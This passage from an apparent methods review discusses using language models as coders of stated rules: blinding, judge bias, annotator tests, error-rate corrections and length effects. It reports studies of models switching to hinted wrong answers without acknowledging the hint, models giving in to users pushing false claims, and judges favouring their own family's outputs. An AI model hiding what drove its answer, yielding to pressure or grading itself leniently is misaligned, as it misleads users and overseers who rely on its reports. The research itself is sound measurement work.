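Even if coders usually guess correctly who stated a rule, hiding the responses prevents them from choosing the reading that fits a particular speaker's behaviour. They may still be stricter with models in general, which the researcher can test by swapping the labels on some rules. Coders who helped run the experiment may also remember typical responses, so it is better to recruit people who weren't involved. Published reports should explain how the blinding worked. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological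 interventions* found that all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they maintained it.

### When rule and response share a prompt

When a language model is the coder, its verdict depends on everything in the prompt, whereas a human coder can at least read the rule before the response. If a prompt includes both the rule and the response and asks whether the response violates the rule, the coded rule c(x) can become c(x, b(x)), a prediction that depends on the response b(x).

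The model's reading can then change from one item to the next. Under "a good amount", the model might accept "red" for a drawing that is 30 percent red and "white" for one that is 60 percent red, although no single cut-off allows both. If the model returns only verdicts, the researcher has no record of the readings and may not notice the change.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra text can sway a model's verdict. Four language models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks, and could use tools to inspect the results. The researchers then added one false sentence saying that an expert had already judged the work a success or a failure, whichever contradicted the model's original verdict. This overturned up to 40 percent of correct verdicts. In one case, the model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred, then failed the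 agent anyway. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude models' reversals of correct verdicts, the model likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the added sentence.

The false notes changed verdicts in both directions, though claims of failure did more damage in four of the five datasets. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. A speaker's response alone may bias a model less than these notes did, because it is not an expert's verdict, and notes that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as filler text of the same length.

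Telling the model to disregard what it has seen may not work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about earlier evaluations, including a previous score, shifted models' scores. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the shift.

Separating prediction from comparison is more reliable. In one conversation, the model receives the rule and the items and returns a prediction for each item. A program then compares the predictions with the responses. Blinding a model this way takes little effort, because a fresh conversation with no memory feature contains no information about the responses unless the researcher adds it.

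## Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of stated rules in a few hours. Researchers use models for this in two ways. In the first, the model reads a rule and a list of items and returns a coded rule. In the second, it reads the rule and a response and decides whether the response breaks the rule.

A model's predictions are easier to check than its verdicts. For "When a good amount of it is red", a model returns thirteen entries, which a person can check for consistency in a minute. The same entries then score every participant who gave that reply. If 100 participants gave it, a model giving verdicts would make 1,300 judgements, and each could rest on a different reading of "a good amount". Anyone checking those verdicts would also have to look at the responses, which risks contamination.

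Verdicts are hard to avoid when the response is prose. Most published studies of language models as coders examine verdicts or labels for texts, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well models turn rules into predictions.

### Three classifiers on the same reasoning

The clearest warning comes from a study of the reasoning that models write out before answering. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 models 498 exam questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three classifiers to decide whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint:

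- A phrase search looked for 38 patterns such as "the professor suggested". It counted 74.4 percent of the cases as faithful.
- A pipeline ran the same search and passed the cases it missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. It counted 82.6 percent.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It counted 69.7 percent.

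The 74.4 percent for the phrase search is less certain than the other two figures, because the paper's breakdown by hint type implies about 82 percent.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depended heavily on the type of hint. Sycophancy hints gave someone's opinion, consistency hints referred to an earlier answer by the model, and metadata hints placed the answer in data attached to the question.

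| Type of hint | Cases | Faithful according to pipeline | Faithful according to Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Young traces the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". A model might write that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The phrase search counts this case as faithful because the text *mentions* the hint. Sonnet looks for *dependence*, meaning that the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer, and counts the case as unfaithful because the model credits its own analysis.

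The counts for sycophancy hints support the explanation that Sonnet was stricter. The pipeline labeled 883 cases "faithful" that Sonnet labeled "unfaithful", and the reverse happened in only two cases. Given how often each classifier used the label "faithful", kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, so the observed 0.06 was close to the maximum and doesn't imply near-random coding. For metadata hints, 151 disagreements went in one direction and 297 in the other, so a difference in strictness can't fully explain them.

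The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the pipeline and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90).

Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which classifier was most accurate. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several classifiers. This usefully warns readers that results vary, but the true value may lie outside the range if the classifiers use different definitions. Choosing one definition first and then comparing coders who use it would be better.

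The same ambiguity can affect stated rules. Suppose a loan officer says, "I noticed the applicant's age, but I went by income." A coder who looks for mentions will include age in the rule, while one who looks for dependence will leave it out and predict the same decision for two applicants who differ only in age. A codebook therefore has to specify when a mentioned factor counts as part of the rule. The size of Young's gaps doesn't carry over to stated rules, because none of the classifiers derived predictions from a rule. Coding a rule's predictions also gives some protection, since a passing mention affects the score only if it changes a prediction.

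### Two validations against human coders

Model coders have done better on more tightly defined tasks. In the text game studied by Zheng and colleagues, players had to work out a hidden rule, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, and then state it. The model Qwen3.5-27B scored each statement 0 for a wrong rule, 1 for a partly correct one or 2 for a correct one. Two people also scored 99 of these statements. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.795 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.79 between each of them and the model.

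The model had an easier job than most coders of stated rules. Its instructions included the correct rule, examples of answers that deserved each score, and a direction not to penalise different wording. It only had to compare one rule with another, not work out what a vague sentence predicts. The sample also contained 33 statements at each score, although most of the models' statements in the full study scored 0. Agreement beyond chance is usually lower when one code dominates, so the figures may overstate how reliable the scores were in the full study.

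*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a closer parallel, compares what players say they will do with what they then do. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The experiment had 234 human participants, most of whom played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Players could chat in three of the four treatments, and some messages stated a rule, such as *tit-for-tat* (copy the partner's last move) or *grim trigger* (after one defection, never cooperate again).

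The coder in this study was a 357-line program, not a language model. It searched for about 1,150 wordings, and its only input was the players' messages, so their moves could not affect the coding. Anwar and Georgalos checked it against two criteria proposed by Baranski, Cooper and Lee.

The first criterion is that automatic coding agrees with human coding at least as well as two people agree with each other. Two people coded 200 chat episodes. The researchers developed the program on half of the episodes and tested it on the rest, where it matched the final human label for the player's strategy 87.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.762). The two people had matched each other 77.3 percent of the time (kappa 0.601). The program met the criterion on 10 of 13 coded features. This comparison somewhat favours the program, because its labels were compared with ones the people had already discussed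 and corrected, while each person's labels were compared with the other's first attempt.

The second criterion is that the study's conclusions should stay the same whichever coding the researchers use.

| Result | Human coding | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that contained a rule | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Stated rules that the next move followed | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Threats carried out after the partner defected | 60.9% of 23 | 47.4% of 19 |

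The main result, that players usually followed the rules they stated, hardly changed. The figure for threats changed by more than 13 points, but under both codings players carried out threats much less reliably than promises. The second criterion is particularly useful for stated rules because it tests the faithfulness rate directly, whereas agreement on labels may have little effect on the score.

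The codebook also had a label for incomplete rules. A player who promised to cooperate as long as the partner did, without saying what would happen otherwise, received the label "conditional, unspecified", and the researchers made no prediction for moves after the partner defected. The program overused this label, giving it to six of the 18 statements in the test half that people had coded as grim trigger. It therefore treated some definite threats as undetermined.

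As an extra check, Anwar and Georgalos gave the same codebook to a language model, Claude Opus 5. On 286 statements, it matched the final human labels 85.3 percent of the time (kappa 0.638), while the two human coders agreed with each other 83.2 percent of the time (kappa 0.620). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that sufficiently capable models agree with human coders about as well as human coders agree with one another, even when using detailed codebooks written for earlier studies.

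### The alternative annotator test

A researcher who wants to replace human coders needs a way to decide whether a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that needs at least three human coders and between 50 and 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one human coder.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the left-out person agree with the remaining coders.
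3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for each human coder, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

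Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla code 100 items, and the researcher leaves out Ana. The model agrees with Ben and Carla better than Ana does on 15 items, Ana does better on 10, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.90 and Ana's is 0.85. With ε at 0.1, the model wins (p is about 0.002). If the 15 and the 10 were reversed, the model would trail Ana by 0.05, which is within ε, but 100 items would be too few to rule out a deficit of 0.1 or more (p is about 0.16).

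On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues examined, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results were less encouraging on a later version of the test, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present in *AltRA-Test*. This version no longer requires the same people to code every item. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks that disagreement within the group rises by no more than about 10 percent. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35 percent of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 47 percent with each model's best prompt out of five. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of text is little reason to skip the test on another.

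Both tests compare a model's judgments with those that human coders share. If the coders all misread "unless" in the same way, a model that makes the same mistake will pass and one that reads it correctly may fail.

The quality of the human coding also affects how hard the test is. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, studied how 60 language models respond when a user keeps pushing them, for example to agree that 5 × 9 is 54. Six language models coded whether each model held its position or gave in, and used 17 further codes for how it did so, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. Three people coded 50 of the same conversations. On the 17 codes, alpha was 0.46 among the three people and 0.66 among the six models.

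Parikh, one of the three people, then reviewed all three sets of human labels using written rules, accepting 113 additional marks and rejecting 73. This raised the human alpha to 0.79 and reversed the result of the alternative annotator test. Four of the six models had passed against the original labels, but none passed against the reviewed ones, although the majority vote of all six still won against two of the three people. The models' labels were the same in both tests, but each person's labels now predicted the others' much better, which made each person harder to beat.

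Neither result settles whether the models were good enough. The original human labels were a low standard, and the reviewed ones were not independent, because one person made every ruling and at least three of the models had already proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks. Parikh offers some evidence that the review corrected real omissions. The review brought Parikh's labels much closer to those of a second person who had never seen the models' marks, with kappa rising from 0.33 to 0.83 on one code and from 0.26 to 0.80 on another. For stated rules, it makes sense to train human coders until they agree reasonably well on practice material and then test the models against labels that nobody has reviewed.

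A good codebook can help the models as much as the people. The six coders' agreement with Parikh on whether a model had held its position was higher with the finished codebook (kappa of 0.84 to 0.91) than with a set of rules Parikh had written before reading the conversations closely (0.68 to 0.81).

### Correcting the rate for coder error

A coder that passes such a test will still make mistakes, and these can bias the violation rate even when they are rare. The bias depends on two properties of the coder. *Sensitivity* is the share of real violations that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of compliant responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. If θ is the true violation rate, the share of responses that the coder flags is:

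p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model flags 20 percent of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true violation rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 14.3 percent. In that case, 1,000 responses would contain 143 violations, of which the model flags 114. It also wrongly flags 86 of the 857 compliant responses, so 43 percent of its flags are false. When the two error rates are equal, the formula is the same as the one for correcting a speaker's application errors.

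Researchers usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also coded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. If people had checked 100 violations and 100 compliant responses in the example, the 95 percent interval would run from about 5 to 22 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because compliant responses are so common that a small change in the rate of false flags greatly changes the corrected rate. With a specificity of 0.8, the corrected rate would be zero. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of response needs more checking.

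A comparison of people and models needs separate estimates of the coder's error rates for each group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, and the same objection applies here. Suppose the coder flags 20 percent of responses in both groups, but its specificity is 0.9 for models and 0.85 for people, perhaps because people's short replies are easier to misread. The corrected rates are then 14.3 percent for models and 7.7 percent for people. Using 0.9 for both groups would give 14.3 percent for each and hide the difference.

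*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels in another way. The researcher has the model code everything and people code a random sample. The average difference between the two in the sample then corrects the model's overall figure:

estimate = model's rate on all responses + (human rate − model's rate) in the sample

Suppose the model flags 20 percent of all responses. In a sample of 200 that people also check, it flags 40 and they find 29 violations. The model therefore overcounts by 5.5 percentage points in the sample, and the corrected estimate is 20 − 5.5, or 14.5 percent. The method also works for other statistics, such as the effect of one variable on another, and it can be more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased when the checked sample differs from the rest of the data.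 The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when violations are more or less common in the sample than in the rest of the data, provided that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. But a vague rule may have no correct label, and then the correction only makes the model's coding match the human coders' reading of the rule.

### Favouring the coder's own family

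Language models often judge their own output too leniently, and sometimes that of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a test. They calculated how much more often a judge wrongly passed its own failures than those of unrelated models. On the programming tasks, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, although 97 percent of its verdicts were correct overall. A model used as a coder can therefore be very accurate and still distort a comparison. For most of the other judges the ratio was between 1 and 2, and on the simpler writing instructions only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias.

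Hiding the speaker's name removed only about 8 percent of this bias in a study of medical answers (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026). The bias varies between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own output down.

The simplest precaution is to choose a coder unrelated to any model in the study. If that isn't possible, several coders from different companies are better than one, though Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced the bias without eliminating it. Parikh repeated the analysis three times, each time leaving out the coders from one company, and the differences between companies remained. For example, Anthropic's models still stood out for naming users' feelings when no Anthropic model did the coding.

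A coder that only predicts is not shown the response, so it can't score a particular violation leniently. It could still favour models from its own family when a rule is vague. If a Claude model has to decide where "a good amount" begins, it may choose the point at which it would itself start to say "red", and another Claude model may well switch at the same point. The second model would then seem more faithful than a person who stated the same rule. None of these studies tested this, but a researcher could have models from several families code the same vague rules and check whether each coder's predictions best fit models from its own family.

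### Filling gaps without saying so

Human coders also fill gaps in rules, but they can ask the researcher what to do. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even with a fairly detailed rubric, a model has to decide whether a borderline case fits. The output may then contain a definite label with no sign that the rule did not settle the case.

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, measured this kind of ambiguity in content moderation on Reddit. They gave a model a community's rules and a decision to remove or approve a post. They had it cite a rule, record whether the opposite decision could also be defended, and then classify the decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. In a representative sample, the model classified 92 percent of decisions as defensible, but 18 percent of cases as ambiguous.

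The researchers then had the model review the same 37,286 decisions with the rules written at three levels of detail. More detailed rules reduced the share of ambiguous cases by 10.8 percentage points but barely changed the share of defensible decisions, so vague rules made decisions harder to settle without making them look like violations. The study's main measure counts undetermined cases as compliant. This is reasonable for moderators, but it would favor vague speakers in a comparison of how faithfully people follow their stated rules. The model also saw each decision before assessing it, which may have made the decision easier to defend.

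A coder of stated rules can use the same idea without seeing the response. The researcher asks the model, in separate conversations, whether the rule allows "red" for a drawing and whether it allows "white". If both answers are yes, the item is undetermined. Disagreement between several models, like disagreement between human followers, is another sign of a gap in the rule. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) similarly defines a rule's ambiguity by how much people would disagree about whether concrete actions are consistent with it.

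Requiring evidence for each prediction also helps. Parikh's coders had to support every code with an exact quotation, and the program used by Anwar and Georgalos returned the words that had triggered each label. A model coding stated rules should also quote the words that settle each item. Before the main study, the researcher can test the model on rules with known gaps. For example, a model that returns thirteen definite predictions for "When it looks red to me" is not ready for use.

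## Length differences between human and model reports

A coder can easily quote the words that settle each item when the rule is short, such as "I refuse, unless it was a gift", but this is much harder when the rule is a 100-word procedure. If models write longer rules than people, length alone could make one group look more faithful to its stated rules than the other.

### How long the reports are

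The best measurements come from explanations of single judgements, not from stated rules. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) compared human and model explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. Four human experts averaged 14 words per explanation, and four Llama and Qwen models averaged between 16 and 22. The models also gave reasons for nearly all three possible labels on each item, while people gave reasons for an average of 1.76. This is partly because the prompt asked the models for every distinct explanation of each label, although it allowed them to decline.

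In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people and 12 models compared pairs of chatbot answers on five criteria, such as truthfulness, and gave a reason for each choice. People's reasons averaged 30 words. The models' reasons averaged 33 words when one reply covered all five criteria, and 65 when each criterion had its own query. The longer reasons contained little more of what people had mentioned, scoring 31 percent on an automatic measure of this overlap, compared with 29 percent for the models' shorter ones.

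Beger and colleagues collected rules for grid puzzles from people and models, and the examples they quote vary widely in length. For the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, the person used 24 words, Claude 13, o3 35 and Gemini 47. For another puzzle, a person and o3 each used 19 words and Claude used 36. The longest example, a five-step procedure from o3, has just over 100 words. Some words in people's rules described the experiment's software, such as an instruction to press the "Copy" button, and were no help in predicting anything about the puzzle.

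A short report may also leave out conditions that the speaker uses. Loo and colleagues note that people in an earlier rule-learning experiment described their rules much less specifically than they seemed to apply them.

Models therefore probably write more than people on average. Their average length in these studies ranges from about 1.1 to 2.2 times the human average, and much of that variation comes from how the question was worded. Researchers should measure length in their own study before deciding how to deal with it.

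### Requirements and exceptions

Suppose a person who summarises news articles says, "I include the main event." A model says that it includes the main event, names the people involved, gives the date, leaves out quotations and offers no opinion. A summary that breaks any of these five requirements violates the model's rule. If each of *k* independent requirements fails on a share *f* of items, the violation rate is:

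v = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With *f* at 5 percent, the violation rate is 5 percent for one requirement, 14 percent for three, 23 percent for five and 40 percent for ten. A person who states one requirement and a model that states five could be equally reliable on each requirement and still have faithfulness rates of 95 and 77 percent. However, the requirements may not fail independently. The violation rate for five requirements would be 5 percent if all five always failed together, perhaps on articles that the model misunderstands, and 25 percent if no two ever did.

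Exceptions usually have the opposite effect, because they reduce coverage. The shop clerk in the earlier example refused 12 of 20 refund requests and paid eight, including all five for gifts. Suppose four other requests were for faulty goods and the clerk paid two of them. Of the 11 ordinary requests left, the clerk paid one and refused ten, and forgot to explain the shop's policy in three of those refusals. The table scores this behaviour against five rules, assuming that a rule doesn't apply to cases covered by its exceptions.

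| Stated rule | Items with a prediction | Violations | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I refuse" | 20 of 20 | 8 | 60% |
| "I refuse and explain our policy" | 20 of 20 | 11 | 45% |
| "I refuse, unless it was a gift" | 15 of 20 | 3 | 80% |
| "I refuse, unless it was a gift or faulty" | 11 of 20 | 1 | 91% |
| "I refuse and explain our policy, unless it was a gift or faulty" | 11 of 20 | 4 | 64% |

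Adding a requirement lowers the score and adding exceptions raises it, so the longest rule scores close to the shortest. The score also depends on how the coder reads an exception. If it means that the clerk *pays*, the rules in the third and fourth rows both score 85 percent, and mentioning faulty goods makes no difference. A researcher therefore can't predict from word count whether a longer rule will score higher or lower, and has to count the requirements and exceptions in each coded rule.

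Long reports also give a coder more chances to pick the wrong words. A speaker may mention an option only to reject it, as the poker players did when Wang's phrase-searching program misread their decisions. If there are only two responses, such a mistake reverses the prediction, so a match is scored as a violation or vice versa. Most speakers follow their rules more often than they break them, so random mistakes like this will usually lower the score.

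### Whether longer text sways the judge

In nearly all the research on how length affects language-model judges, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one. None of the studies below had a judge work out what a stated rule predicts, so they are only indirect evidence about coders.

The best-known early evidence comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked to be detailed.

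Newer studies disagree about how much of this preference remains:

- Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several released in 2026. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.
- Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding content. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The preference for length was strongest in Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), and weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers, at −0.12.
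- Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9 percent of comparisons and people in 60.2 percent. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the answers were of similar length, but the gap was 9 points when one was at least twice as long.
- Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two summaries won 74 percent of decided comparisons. This fell to 57 percent after the researchers held all summaries to nearly the same length.

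Soumik's design isolates the effect of length best, because in the other studies the longer answers may also be better. But it used only 50 padded pairs, so Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs and may be chance. The near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues report are surprisingly low, since a judge that shared people's mild preference for longer answers, as measured in *PRIMEAPE*, should show a larger one. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of judging instructions, so their result is weak evidence that newer models ignore length in every task.

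Formatting may matter more than length. Four of the five judges Soumik tested responded more strongly to headings and lists than to padding. Two people preferred the formatted version in 57 percent of 30 pairs, while four of the judges preferred it in 73 to 97 percent. This is another reason to remove formatting from stated rules before coding them.

A judge can also make more mistakes on long text without favouring it. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that four judges generally became less accurate as length increased on three of six datasets. On a fourth dataset, some judges became more accurate.

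Length can influence human readers too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A human coder might also find a long rule more convincing and give its author the benefit of the doubt.

A researcher can test whether length sways coders by padding some short rules with sentences that add no requirement or exception, then giving each version to different coders, or to the same model in separate conversations. If predictions differ more often between the short and padded versions than between two codings of the same short version, length is swaying the coders.

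### Word limits and fixed forms

The simplest remedy is to limit the length of every report, but models often miss such limits. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a given length, between 7 and 60 percent of first drafts came within 10 percent of the target. A program then counted the words and returned each draft until it fitted, which worked for all but 4 of 800 summaries within 100 attempts. Repeated rewriting is riskier for a stated rule, because the model may drop a different condition each time. Equal length also doesn't guarantee fair judging. When summaries were equal in length and judges couldn't call a tie, they reversed their verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs after the order of the two summaries changed.

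A more serious problem is that a length limit that feels natural to people may cut off conditions that a model uses. Suppose a model handles refunds exactly as the clerk did, and would say, "I refuse, unless it was a gift or faulty." If the limit leaves room only for "I refuse", the model's faithfulness rate falls from 91 to 60 percent although its behaviour is the same. The limit does not change the rate for a person who would have said only "I refuse". Any limit should therefore be generous, and the researcher should ask every speaker whether it made them leave something out.

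Asking for an explanation of a certain length can also change the decisions. When language models chose between risky options in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), asking for a one-sentence explanation moved the choices of most of the conversational models closer to those of an idealised rational decision-maker. Collecting decisions and rules in separate conversations, as Mittal did, avoids this.

A fixed form controls length more strictly than a length limit does. Nemitz and colleagues compared people's and models' colour rules as percentages, so neither group could gain or lose by writing more. Coders are also less likely to mistake a rejected option for the rule when they use a form. As with other structured questions, though, speakers may invent a rule to fill in the form, and any condition the form has no field for is lost.

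### Splitting a rule into claims

A researcher can leave reports at their natural length and score each claim separately. In the news summary example, the model that stated five requirements then averages 95 percent, the same as the person who stated one. This removes the penalty for stating more requirements, and it suits comparisons between people and models better than a word limit because neither has to omit anything.

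The coder needs a rule for "and" and "or", because some sentences change their meaning when split. It depends on whether the word joins conditions or responses:

| Stated rule | Can the coder split it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I refuse if it's used **or** over a month old" | Yes | Either condition is enough for a refusal |
| "I refuse if it's used **and** over a month old" | No | Neither condition is enough alone |
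| "If it's used, I refuse **and** explain our policy" | Yes | The clerk promises both |
| "If it's used, I offer a repair **or** a voucher" | No | The clerk promises only one of the two |

If the coder split the last rule into "I offer a repair" and "I offer a voucher", a clerk who always offers exactly one of them would score 50 percent instead of 100. The "and" in "I approve teachers and nurses" can also mislead the coder, because the rule covers anyone who is either. In "I refuse and explain our policy, unless it was a gift", the exception probably applies to both claims, so the coder has to attach it to each.

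Splitting a rule into claims lets trivial claims raise the score. A model that adds "I read every request" and "I reply in English" will probably satisfy both every time, which raises its average. The researcher can set aside claims that nearly every speaker would satisfy, using the same comparison with an uninformed observer that exposes overly general rules. Reporting the number of claims and the score for the whole rule also helps, since someone relying on all five requirements will still find one broken in 23 percent of summaries.

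### Matching, regression and rewriting

Matching means comparing only reports of similar length. When it measured biases other than length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) kept a pair of answers only if the rejected answer was no more than twice as long as the chosen one. Matching reports of stated rules this way could discard the longest model reports and the shortest human ones, leaving speakers who aren't typical of their group.

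Regression keeps all the reports and estimates the effect of length statistically. Dubois and colleagues modelled the probability that an answer wins as:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The three terms represent the quality of the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero after fitting gives an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this adjustment, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent between the concise and detailed versions. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

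*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that this correction needs both long and short answers from every model. If every person writes about 15 words and every model about 60, an analyst can't separate the effect of length from the difference between people and models. Adjusting for length could also remove part of what the speaker said, because the extra words in a stated rule may be real requirements or exceptions rather than padding. Counting those requirements and exceptions directly is safer than using word count as a substitute.

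The last option is to rewrite every report to the same length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes ConCISE, a measure of wordiness that shortens an answer in several ways and has a language model check that the meaning is preserved. A stricter check for stated rules is to have one person rewrite the rule and other people code the original and rewritten versions separately, all without seeing the responses. If the predictions differ on any item, the rewrite may have lost some of the rule's meaning, and another coder should compare the two texts.

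This check takes more work than coding the original once, so rewriting a sample that includes both people's and models' rules usually makes more sense than rewriting every report. If the original and rewritten versions lead to the same predictions in both groups, the researcher can code the remaining reports as they stand.
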